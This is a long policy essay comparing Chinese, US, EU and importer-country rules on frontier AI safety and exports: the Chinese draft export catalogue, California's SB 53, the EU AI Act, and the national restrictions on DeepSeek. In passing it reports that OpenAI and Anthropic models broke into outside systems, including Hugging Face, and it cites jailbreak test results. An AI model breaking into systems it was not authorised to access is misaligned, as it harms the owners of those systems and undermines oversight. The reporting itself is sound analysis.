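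Chinese regulators check generative AI services against a national standard on basic security requirements, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, not compulsory, but regulators rely on it when they decide whether to register a service, so a company that ignored it would probably not be registered. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

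The standard grew out of TC260-003, a February 2024 technical document that sets numerical pass marks. A model must refuse at least 95% of sampled questions that it should refuse and no more than 5% of those that it should answer. These pass marks are more exact than most Western safety frameworks. But the questions mainly test for the 31 risks, so a model could pass and still write a working exploit on request.

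The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2025, is much closer to what Anthropic or OpenAI mean by safety. It covers loss of human control, help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the risk that criminals will adapt open models. However, it is only guidance, so it doesn't require companies to run tests, and they can't be fined for ignoring it.

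China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is binding, but its new article on AI gives developers no specific duty to test a model. In it, the state promises to support research, improve ethical rules and strengthen its monitoring of risks.

| Chinese rule | Does it bind developers? | Harms it covers | Does it reach exports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Yes | Forbidden content, discrimination, privacy, intellectual property | No |
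| GB/T 45654-2025 | Not formally, but regulators use it to register services | 31 risks, mostly in what a model writes | No |
| Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | No | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, among others | Only as advice |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Yes, but the AI article gives them no specific duty | Network and data security, AI risks in general | Not for models that run abroad |

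China's trial measures on ethics review in science and technology, in force since December 2023, are a partial exception. They apply to research, regardless of where the finished product will be used. Organisations that do ethically sensitive AI research need an ethics committee of at least seven people, the same minimum as in DeepSeek's new policy. Some projects, such as highly autonomous decision systems for settings where people could get hurt, also need a second review by outside experts. An ethics review can stop a project, but the measures set no limits on what a model can be capable of when its developer publishes the weights.

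### The draft export catalogue

China has kept a list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence, since 2001. On 16 October 2026, the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies to it, of which 23 concern AI. The official notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), groups the AI technologies under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. (MOFCOM is the commerce ministry.)

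Across all fields, the draft would ban exports of 14 technologies and require a licence for 26. The bans would cover AI that generates and mutates malicious code, according to the ministry's answers to questions, reproduced in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The Associated Press article *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that they would also cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and agents designed for national defence or critical infrastructure.

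Large models fall into the licensed group if they meet any one of three criteria. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which translates the annex item by item, gives them as follows:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train the model.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- The model ranks among the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

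The draft also restricts agents that can split a task into at least 20 steps, run at least 60 at once and use at least 200 tools.

The criteria for models measure different things, so a model can easily meet one and miss another. Many large Chinese models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, so training them takes much less computation than their size suggests. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters out of 1 trillion and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Moonshot's technical report (2025). Its training therefore took 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²), or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 3% of the first criterion. A model built in the same way but twice as large would meet the second criterion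 and still be far below the first.

None of the three criteria directly measures how dangerous a model is. A small model with extra training on virology could meet none of them and still give real help with a biological weapon.

### What would happen to Kimi K3?

Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max each have more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Chan. K3 probably also met the third criterion when it came out in July 2026. Cheung and Wang report that it beat every rival in blind tests on a leaderboard for front-end web coding. However, the ministries haven't named the evaluations that would count.

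The draft would treat K3 and a successor of similar size very differently, depending on how Moonshot supplied them.

| What Moonshot does | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Leaves K3's weights online, where they have been since July | Nothing, because the technology is already public |
| Sells access to K3 or a successor through an API, website or app | Nothing |
| Publishes a successor's weights | A licence, issued automatically |
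| Runs a successor on its own cloud abroad | A licence, which can be automatic |
| Installs an unpublished successor on a foreign bank's servers | An ordinary licence |
| Sells a successor's intellectual property to a foreign company | An ordinary licence |

According to ifeng's text, the ministry says it will "basically" grant automatic licences as soon as the company reports the export. An official who approves an application on arrival can't first check whether the model helps people hack banks. Moonshot could also publish a successor model before installing it for the foreign bank. It would then apparently need no ordinary licence, because the draft doesn't cover technology that is already public.

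For preventing misuse, this order is almost backwards. Open release is the one step a developer can't reverse, and it gives the model to people nobody has checked. Installing the model for one known bank is much less risky, but it would face the closest scrutiny. The exemption for hosted services makes more sense for safety, because Moonshot can filter and monitor its own API, but the ministry's exemption doesn't require it to. FAR.AI's tests in May 2026 found that DeepSeek's API did almost nothing to stop jailbreaks, and the draft would exempt that service too.

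The exemption also favours access that sends foreigners' data to servers in China. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) adds that lightweight versions that run on a user's own device are exempt too. Both exemptions are likely to help Chinese companies keep selling abroad, as Reuters also pointed out in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

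### Registration is already compulsory

The catalogue was still a draft in early November, when China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) described the controls as proposed. The public could comment until 15 November. Until the final version takes effect, however, companies must register before exporting anything on the draft list. This requirement began on the day of the announcement and also applies to exports already under way.

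Registration covers sales of ownership, licences for use abroad, and cases where a foreign party takes control of the technology's owner. MOFCOM can add other cases by notice. It asks for the names of the exporter and recipient, the destination country, the technology's purpose and the value of the deal, but not for test results. The exporter decides for itself whether its technology is on the list.

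DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the process within a week. On 22 October, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said that both companies had registered for open releases and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Token Runner reports that MiniMax confirmed this to the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day. Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) quotes the CCTV-linked account as adding that AI companies "can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual".

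Moonshot's next release suggests that the account was right. The company published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, while the registration duty was in force, and Britain's AISI then found that the model refused none of the institute's hacking tasks. Whether or not Moonshot registered the model, the interim rules didn't stop the company from publishing a highly capable model without effective safeguards against hacking.

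### Safety, or keeping technology at home?

The commerce ministry gives safety as its first reason for the AI controls. It warns that groups outside any government's control could use AI-generated malicious code against critical infrastructure, and says it wants AI to stay "under human control", in the Associated Press's translation. Some of the controls would count as rules against misuse in any country, such as the ban on exporting tools that write and disguise malware and the licence requirement for AI that finds software vulnerabilities. The biology part of the draft would also ban exports of techniques that make pathogens more dangerous by passing them repeatedly through hosts or cell cultures.

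Yet it isn't clear whether those items would cover a general model that is good at hacking. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) discusses the proposal alongside the availability of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. That model can write complete exploits, and the draft wouldn't affect copies of it because the weights are already public. The ministries may have had specialised tools in mind, in which case the rule would not cover the models that AISI, CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute have been most concerned about.

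Much of the rest of the list has little to do with misuse. It includes designs for AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, chip packaging, and the technology behind clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. Nobody can build malware with a packaging technique. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced, which makes sense for protecting an industrial lead. A dangerous capability doesn't become harmless because a competitor has a better version. (The top-ten criterion has the same flaw as DeepSeek's tiers, since a model can drop out of it without changing at all.)

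Chinese commentators openly say the controls have an economic purpose. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the aim is to prevent an outflow of core technologies. In the same article, Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, says the catalogue protects China's economic and technological interests and stops others from "cherry-picking" its best work. An analyst at Omdia, a technology research company, told the Associated Press that the proposal could be seen as a response to Western sovereignty requirements on technologies such as AI and telecommunications.

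Beijing had also been tightening its hold on AI companies for months. Rules that took effect on 1 July gave the government broad powers to undo completed deals and block transfers of sensitive technology (Tan, 2026, *China wants the world to use its AI*). The authorities ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that Chinese founders had moved to Singapore. Reuters reported on 7 July that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to limit foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. They also raised the idea of treating theft or leaks of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law (Cheung and Wang).

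Keeping technology in China therefore explains more of the draft than safety does, but it doesn't explain why open releases get automatic licences. A government that only wanted to keep its best models from foreigners would first restrict the weights of the largest ones. Beijing also wants the rest of the world to use Chinese AI. The ministry offers extra help with technology exports for capacity building among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that 29 countries joined as founders in July. The ministry has set no safety requirement for that help.

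### The debate over open weights in China

People usually cite Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 as evidence that China has committed itself to open models. Xi said that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster thinks people have made too much of this line. The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 national AI plan, before large language models existed, and in the speech it was only part of the first of four points. The second point was about risk, security and "controllability", and Xi closed by calling for better measures against loss of control.

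Mandarin generally uses one word for both safety and security, which makes Chinese leaders' statements about AI safety hard to interpret. When a leader calls for controllable AI, foreign readers may think the concern is a system that escapes its developer, while officials may think it is one that the state can't supervise. Webster argues that Xi would want to prevent both.

Chinese legal scholars have proposed ways to combine openness with control. At a May meeting held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property tribunal, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers of rules for AI models. Developers of basic models would only have to notify the authorities. Frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment before open release. Developers of models that affect national security would normally keep the weights private or open them only within strict limits.

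According to Cheung and Wang, Huang Li, a scholar whose research has state funding, wants a "negative list" based on what a model can do. It would bar developers from publishing weights that would help someone work out how to synthesise parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find weaknesses in computer systems. This would be a strict safety condition on exports. Several current Chinese models might fail the part about computer systems, since GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro are good at finding such weaknesses.

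Like Chen's proposal, the October draft has free, licensed and banned groups, but it leaves out the proposal's main safeguard, a security assessment for frontier models that a company publishes. Those models get an automatic licence instead. Huang's list appears, if at all, only in the draft's items on malware and vulnerability discovery.

A senior engineer at Z.ai argued against stricter control, telling Cheung and Wang that publishing today's largest models changes little because hardly anyone has enough computing power to run them at a scale that would threaten China. The one country that does, the United States, already has better models. This argument is reasonable for China's own national security but weak for everyone else's, because a criminal doesn't need to run a model at national scale, and AISI's simulated attacks with DeepSeek V4 Pro cost very little.

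Cheung and Wang also explain why a government that values control would want open weights. China's ministries, banks and armed forces can run an open model offline on secret data, and no supplier can switch it off. Open release also lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to the best Chinese models, and gets developers around the world to improve those models while China is short of computing power.

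Webster considers two events that might change Beijing's mind. Dissidents could use open models to organise against the party, which he thinks unlikely because officials already watch China's internet so closely. Hackers could also use the models against China itself, which he thought entirely possible in August, though it apparently hadn't happened by then. The October draft gives some support to this second possibility, because the two examples of AI technology the ministry names, malicious code and vulnerability discovery, are both about hacking.

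Webster's main conclusion, that Beijing hasn't settled the balance between openness and control, has also held up, since Beijing has started to register open releases but cleared DeepSeek and MiniMax within a week. In her Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke reads the draft as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply, not as a decision to do so. If it ever does, foreign customers may lose access to new Chinese models for reasons unrelated to whether those models are safe.

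### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the American rule that comes closest to a safety requirement. The state law took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to provide information about safety. The Chinese draft would require an export licence above almost the same threshold.

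Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the most duties. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, what thresholds they use and how they protect their weights from theft. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessment by the time they release a new frontier model. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These risks include help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control.

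SB 53 covers open-weight models because its definition of deploying a model includes making it available to others to modify or copy. An American company that released a frontier model's weights would therefore have to publish its risk assessment too. The duty doesn't depend on where the customers are, so a bank in Jakarta that buys access to Claude benefits from the same documents as one in San Francisco.

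But SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework, but a company can avoid breaking its framework by committing to little in it. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So SB 53 probably wouldn't have stopped Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta from weakening their pledges to pause, though it would have required them to explain material changes publicly.

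In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have set a condition on exports, since a company can't sell a model abroad if it may not release it at all.

SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations also limits what the law could do about Chinese models. Its definition of a developer doesn't depend on nationality, so it might in principle cover a Chinese company that did business in California. But if training Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the model is far below the threshold, and many of the other Chinese models that people worry about may be too.

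### Federal controls and voluntary promises

The US government has come closer to controlling exports of model weights than to setting safety conditions on them. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences worldwide for exporting the weights of advanced closed models, but exempted models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply. Cheung and Wang wrote in August 2026 that the government had no legal tool for controlling model weights. Their claim fits published weights better than hosted models, since the Commerce Department had restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models in June.

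Even the abandoned American rule mainly limited who could have the technology. Like the Chinese draft, it did not cover open weights, and a company could have published them without any safety result.

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary testing framework in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rejects any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the system works like licensing in practice, partly because OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

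If that is right, informal pressure may sometimes act as a safety condition. It would also affect foreign customers, because a model that isn't released at home usually isn't sold abroad either. But a ministry in Nairobi can't rely on that pressure. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without published criteria, a buyer can't tell which models the government tested, what would make a model fail, or whether officials would treat an open-weight release more strictly than a hosted one.

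The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. These steps could improve how the six companies prepare every release, including those sold abroad, but none of the steps makes a foreign sale or an open release depend on a test result.

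In September, Beijing and Washington also set up a dialogue on these risks and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, according to AsiaOne. The channel could help the two governments respond when a model causes harm, but it places no duty on the company that released the model.

The two countries' rules differ most in what a foreign buyer can find out. Someone choosing a large American company's frontier model can read the framework and risk summary that California requires, and the company can be fined if it breaks its own policy. Chinese law offers nothing comparable, so a buyer has to trust DeepSeek to keep its promise to publish the results of its risk assessments. Someone choosing an American open-weight model below California's threshold is in the same position.

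## Can importing countries set their own safety conditions?

Importing countries can set their own safety conditions. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies the same rules to powerful general-purpose models from any country, but by early December 2026 the EU had not publicly taken action under the act against any Chinese developer. Governments that have restricted DeepSeek did so mainly to protect data, and the restrictions had little effect on copies that people run themselves. Poorer importers can block a hosted service or write terms into a contract, but few can test a frontier model.

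### What a buyer can do

A government can make safety a condition of selling in its market, or require it in its own contracts. It can also test models, ban them, or require whoever runs them to add safeguards. Most of these measures work differently once someone has downloaded a model's weights.

| Tool | Hosted service | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Market-access law | Can force changes or block the service | Binds the developer at release and companies that build on the model, but can't recall copies |
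| Procurement terms | Can require test results, logs and notice of changes | Bind the contractor that installs the model, not a developer that never signed |
| Local testing | Possible, but the provider may later change the model | Works well, because the file stays the same |
| Local safeguards | The customer can screen what staff send and receive | The operator can add filters, monitoring and access limits |
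| Ban | Stops most ordinary users | Works on ministries and companies, but not on criminals |

Testing is easier with a download. A ministry that has tested a copy of Qwen knows that the copy will be the same next year, while a company can update a hosted model overnight. The tester also doesn't need the developer's permission. ITPro's *Looking to use DeepSeek R1 in the EU?* describes how researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI checked two versions of R1 against criteria drawn from the AI Act and found security weaknesses. (Both versions were smaller models based on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, so the results don't necessarily apply to the full R1.)

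### What the EU requires

The AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The company's duties depend mainly on how much computation went into training the model. There are two thresholds, 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The law presumes that a model above the higher threshold poses systemic risk.

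| Training computation | Closed model | Free and open-source model |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²³ operations | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data | A copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
| Above 10²⁵ operations | All of the above, plus safety tests, measures to reduce systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity | The same as for a closed model |

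The exemption for open models therefore stops at the higher threshold, above which models are supposed to pose catastrophic risks. Many Chinese models may fall below it, however, because their developers train them so efficiently. Training Moonshot's Kimi K2 took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 30% of the threshold. A successor with twice as many active parameters and twice as much training data would need four times as much computation, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and would just cross it. The number of parameters alone doesn't determine whether a model crosses the threshold, though 张 (2026), in *欧盟的“有条件需要”*, an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, tells Chinese developers that the full set of duties applies to frontier models with 70 billion or more.

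The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The law firm Pinsent Masons discussed this power in 2025 in relation to DeepSeek. The power matters for Chinese models because training computation is a poor guide to whether a model can write working exploits.

Developers also have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. DeepSeek's R1-0528, the model with the 94% jailbreak result, came out in May 2025.

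### The code of practice and its signatories

The act states the duties for systemic-risk models in general terms. The European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) gives developers a detailed way to meet them. Its safety and security chapter requires developers to have a safety framework, assess risks continuously, go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, and assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the company.

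Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese developer. Three months later, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared company policies with the code. It had frameworks to compare for five American companies but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

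A company's signature on the code is weak evidence of what it discloses publicly. Mistral signed but had published no full framework by June 2026. Signatories must give their frameworks to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, but they only have to publish a summary, and only where that is needed to manage the risks. A Kenyan ministry therefore can't count on being able to read the frameworks the AI Office receives.

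A separate EU code covers the labelling of AI-generated content. About 190 organisations, including Meta, had signed it by August 2026, but no Chinese model developer had, according to 张. The computer maker Lenovo was the only Chinese-funded company that 张 found on the list. Reports that Chinese companies stayed out of "the EU code" in 2026 often refer to this code, which does not cover weapons or loss of control.

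### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes or have the model taken off the EU market, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Stan (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The higher figure applies, so the percentage matters only for companies with more than €500 million in turnover. A fine would be difficult to collect from a company with no European assets, and losing market access may be the more serious threat to such a company.

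The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received one (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The Commission didn't name the companies, which may include Chinese developers. The requests are a preliminary step before any formal investigation, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

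Most of the companies may have had to answer only questions about copyright. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The questions about theft and monitoring hardly apply to open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights for free and the developer can't monitor the copies.

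The Commission has publicly pursued only American developers. In October it demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into outside systems, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules.

Limited staff may explain part of the slow start. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor developers, including DeepSeek. But the office's safety unit still had only about 40 people in the autumn, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also notes that the act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the break-in at Hugging Face violated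 the law.

The EU also has reasons not to press Chinese developers too hard. 张 reports that Siemens is building Qwen into its product-design software and that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% by moving to DeepSeek-V3. When the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026, European companies saw how quickly they could lose an American supplier. If a regulator removed Chinese models from the market, European companies would depend more on American ones.

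### When foreign companies follow EU rules elsewhere

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread without a treaty. In the most common form, a company adopts the EU's standard worldwide because running two versions of a product costs more than running one. In another, foreign governments copy the law. Bradford argues that the first form depends on five conditions:

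- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- The regulator has the expertise and the powers to enforce its rules.
- It is willing to set stricter rules than other countries.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as sales to consumers living in the EU.
- Companies can't cheaply make a separate version for the EU.

The EU clearly meets the third condition, but AI makes the others harder to meet. Its market is large, but a developer that gives away weights under the MIT licence earns nothing from European downloads and so loses little by leaving. The AI Office has the legal powers but few staff. European customers can't relocate to avoid the rules, but they can download a model from a company that has never tried to sell to them.

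The fifth condition depends on the type of safeguard. Users everywhere download the same published weights, so if the EU persuaded DeepSeek to improve the refusals trained into them, users in Jakarta would benefit too. Filters on a hosted service are much easier to vary by region, because a company can switch them on for European accounts only.

Developers can also use licences to exclude certain countries. Tencent published its HunyuanVideo model in December 2024 under a licence that doesn't apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Three months earlier, Meta had withheld rights to its Llama 3.2 image-reading models from people and companies based in the EU. The weights were the same everywhere, but the developers could say that they weren't offering them in Europe. The Commission's 2025 guidelines partly address this. If a developer clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model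 into a product sold there takes on the developer's duties, even though it may know very little about how the model was trained.

### Did EU law shape DeepSeek's policy?

DeepSeek's December 2026 policy may be a case of the Brussels effect. Its four risk areas (cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, manipulation and loss of control) are all on the Commission's list of systemic risks, as McNeil quotes it. The Commission's list also includes radiological and nuclear incidents and threats to fundamental rights. In a passage reproduced by the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, DeepSeek says that people call these dangers "systemic" or "frontier" risks and chooses "systemic", the EU's term. American companies mostly say "frontier", "severe" or "catastrophic".

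The timing also fits, since the policy appeared four months after the AI Office gained its powers. DeepSeek's rule against releasing a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable fits too.

However, domestic Chinese influences are a good explanation for much of this. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek refers to red-line categories from the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. DeepSeek's seven-person minimum for its ethics committee matches China's rules on ethics review. Beijing was also moving towards tiered rules for open models, which gave the company a domestic reason to publish tiers. The EU code and the Chinese framework both came out in July 2025 and drew on the same international discussions, so DeepSeek could have arrived at these four risks without reading the code.

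DeepSeek's policy also doesn't follow the code closely where doing so would burden the company most. The code lets a developer do less work on a model that is at least as safe as a reference model, but a newly released reference model must have passed a full risk assessment. Under DeepSeek's policy, a model can qualify for the lowest tier because another developer published the weights of a stronger model, even if that developer didn't assess them properly. Models in this tier must still pass the ordinary safety assessment.

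None of the detailed accounts of the policy report DeepSeek saying that EU law prompted it, so the link is inferred from similar wording and timing. The inference would be much stronger if DeepSeek signed the code or confirmed sending its framework to the AI Office.

### Restrictions on DeepSeek

Data protection and security authorities moved much faster against DeepSeek than the AI Office has. They were using powers that they already had.

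| Place and date | What the authorities did | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | The data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | DeepSeek's own service |
| Taiwan, February 2025 | The government barred public bodies from using it | Public-sector use |
| Australia, February 2025 | The Department of Home Affairs ordered DeepSeek's products off government systems | Government devices and systems |
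| South Korea, February–April 2025 | The privacy commission had new downloads of the app suspended | New users; existing users could continue |
| Germany, June 2025 | Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content | The app, if the companies agreed to remove it |
| Czech Republic, July 2025 | The government banned it in public administration | The app, website and API |

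These authorities were mainly concerned about personal data sent to China and the security of government systems. Those concerns are reasonable, but none of the authorities based its decision on how readily the models help with weapons or hacking. A company could address all of their concerns with a model that never refuses a request.

South Korea's suspension shows that such pressure can work. The privacy commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed, to companies abroad without the users' consent. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and the app returned to app stores about ten weeks after the suspension. Italy had less success at first, because DeepSeek told the regulator that it didn't operate there and that EU law didn't apply to it.

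The Czech cybersecurity agency explicitly exempted open-source DeepSeek models that run locally without contacting the company's servers. The exemption makes sense for protecting data, but it contradicts Laura Caroli's early prediction in *DeepSeek: A Problem or an Opportunity for Europe?*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, that a European restriction on privacy grounds would probably apply no matter who provided the model, including Microsoft's cloud service.

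A ban that names DeepSeek also misses other products built on Chinese models. Hodge (2026), in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*, reports that regulators worry about companies unknowingly using open-source software built on Chinese AI. A procurement rule requiring suppliers to name the base model would reveal more of these cases than a list of banned apps.

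### Kenya, Indonesia and Vietnam

Kenya shows how much a lower-middle-income country can do through partnerships. In November 2024 it became one of ten founding members of an international network of AI safety institutes, and the only one from Africa. The network then ran a joint test of safeguards in ten languages, including Kiswahili, and speakers of each language checked the results. American and Chinese testers are unlikely to do this work for Kenya. But the test used Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, so it provided no evidence about Chinese models, and it didn't cover help with weapons.

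Kenya has a data protection law from 2019 and an AI strategy from 2025, but the strategy doesn't bind suppliers. Huawei built the government's data centre at Konza with Chinese finance. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion package in 2024 that included a data centre, training, work on local-language models and help with secure cloud services. Neither offer is known to have included tests for catastrophic risk, so Kenya would have had to ask for them.

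Indonesia has shown that a middle-income country can enforce a condition against a powerful foreign supplier. In January 2026 it became the first country to block Grok, the chatbot from the American company xAI, because users were making sexualised images of real people with it. Malaysia followed a day later. Both restored access within about three weeks, after X, the social network that offers Grok, promised stronger safeguards. The block worked because Grok was a hosted service, and Indonesia could not have blocked an image model that people were running on their own computers.

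Huawei promised in 2020 to train 100,000 people in Indonesia over five years, and Microsoft promised AI training for 840,000 there as part of a $1.7 billion investment announced in 2024. Courses like these mostly teach people to use and sell technology. They may help a country find engineers who can later test it, but a course in cloud computing doesn't prepare anyone to assess whether a model can help make a pathogen.

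Vietnam has gone further in law, with an AI act that took effect in March 2026. The act applies to foreign suppliers and requires conformity checks for high-risk systems. Like much of the EU's act, it classifies systems mainly by their use. A hospital's diagnostic tool built on Qwen could therefore need a check, but a hacker running the same model on a laptop would not need one.

Testing is hard even for rich countries. Japan's AI Safety Institute first gave GLM-5.3 a score less than a tenth of its later one because of the test settings. Britain's AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, which lowers the cost, but a small team would still need computing power and people who can recognise a bad result. Such a team can probably do more by reading other countries' tests and spending its own time on local languages and uses.

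### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Many of these importers have joined the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a new body led by China. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set it up. The founders include Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Russia. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia and ten African countries among the founders. Vietnam, Brunei, Togo, Iran and Sudan signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

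*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's official summary of the WAICO agreement, mentions safety only as a general aim. It says the organisation is to help AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", but mentions no tests, thresholds or inspections. RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI among WAICO's objectives. WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make systems work together and support open-source AI.

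The work on standards could eventually matter most. If members agreed on tests for dangerous capabilities, a country with no testing institute could require suppliers to pass them. If they adopted something like China's current standard for generative AI, they would get many rules on content and very few on weapons or hacking. Singapore's Straits Times reports that many analysts see WAICO as a rival to Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on chip, AI and mineral supply chains (Lim and Wen, 2026, *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*). This rivalry may give Beijing a reason to make joining easy and keep conditions light.

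China has accepted in principle that importers may set the rules. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative says that those who supply AI to other countries should strictly obey those countries' laws and accept their jurisdiction. China submitted the text again to a UN commission in November 2025 (Government of China, *Contribution by China*, 2025). The initiative isn't binding, but a government such as Indonesia's or Kenya's can quote it when asking a Chinese supplier for test results. It will have more leverage if it asks before signing a contract, and much less over a model its citizens have already downloaded.

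## Can safety standards be spread through market share?

Selling more American AI abroad can spread safeguards, but mainly when customers use a service that the developer runs, and only while they keep using it. Sales of chips, data centres and open-weight models do much less to spread them. The main US programme for promoting AI exports sets conditions on ownership and cybersecurity but doesn't require a safety framework. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in a single evening, which gave foreign buyers a reason to prefer models that no one can withdraw.

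### The argument, step by step

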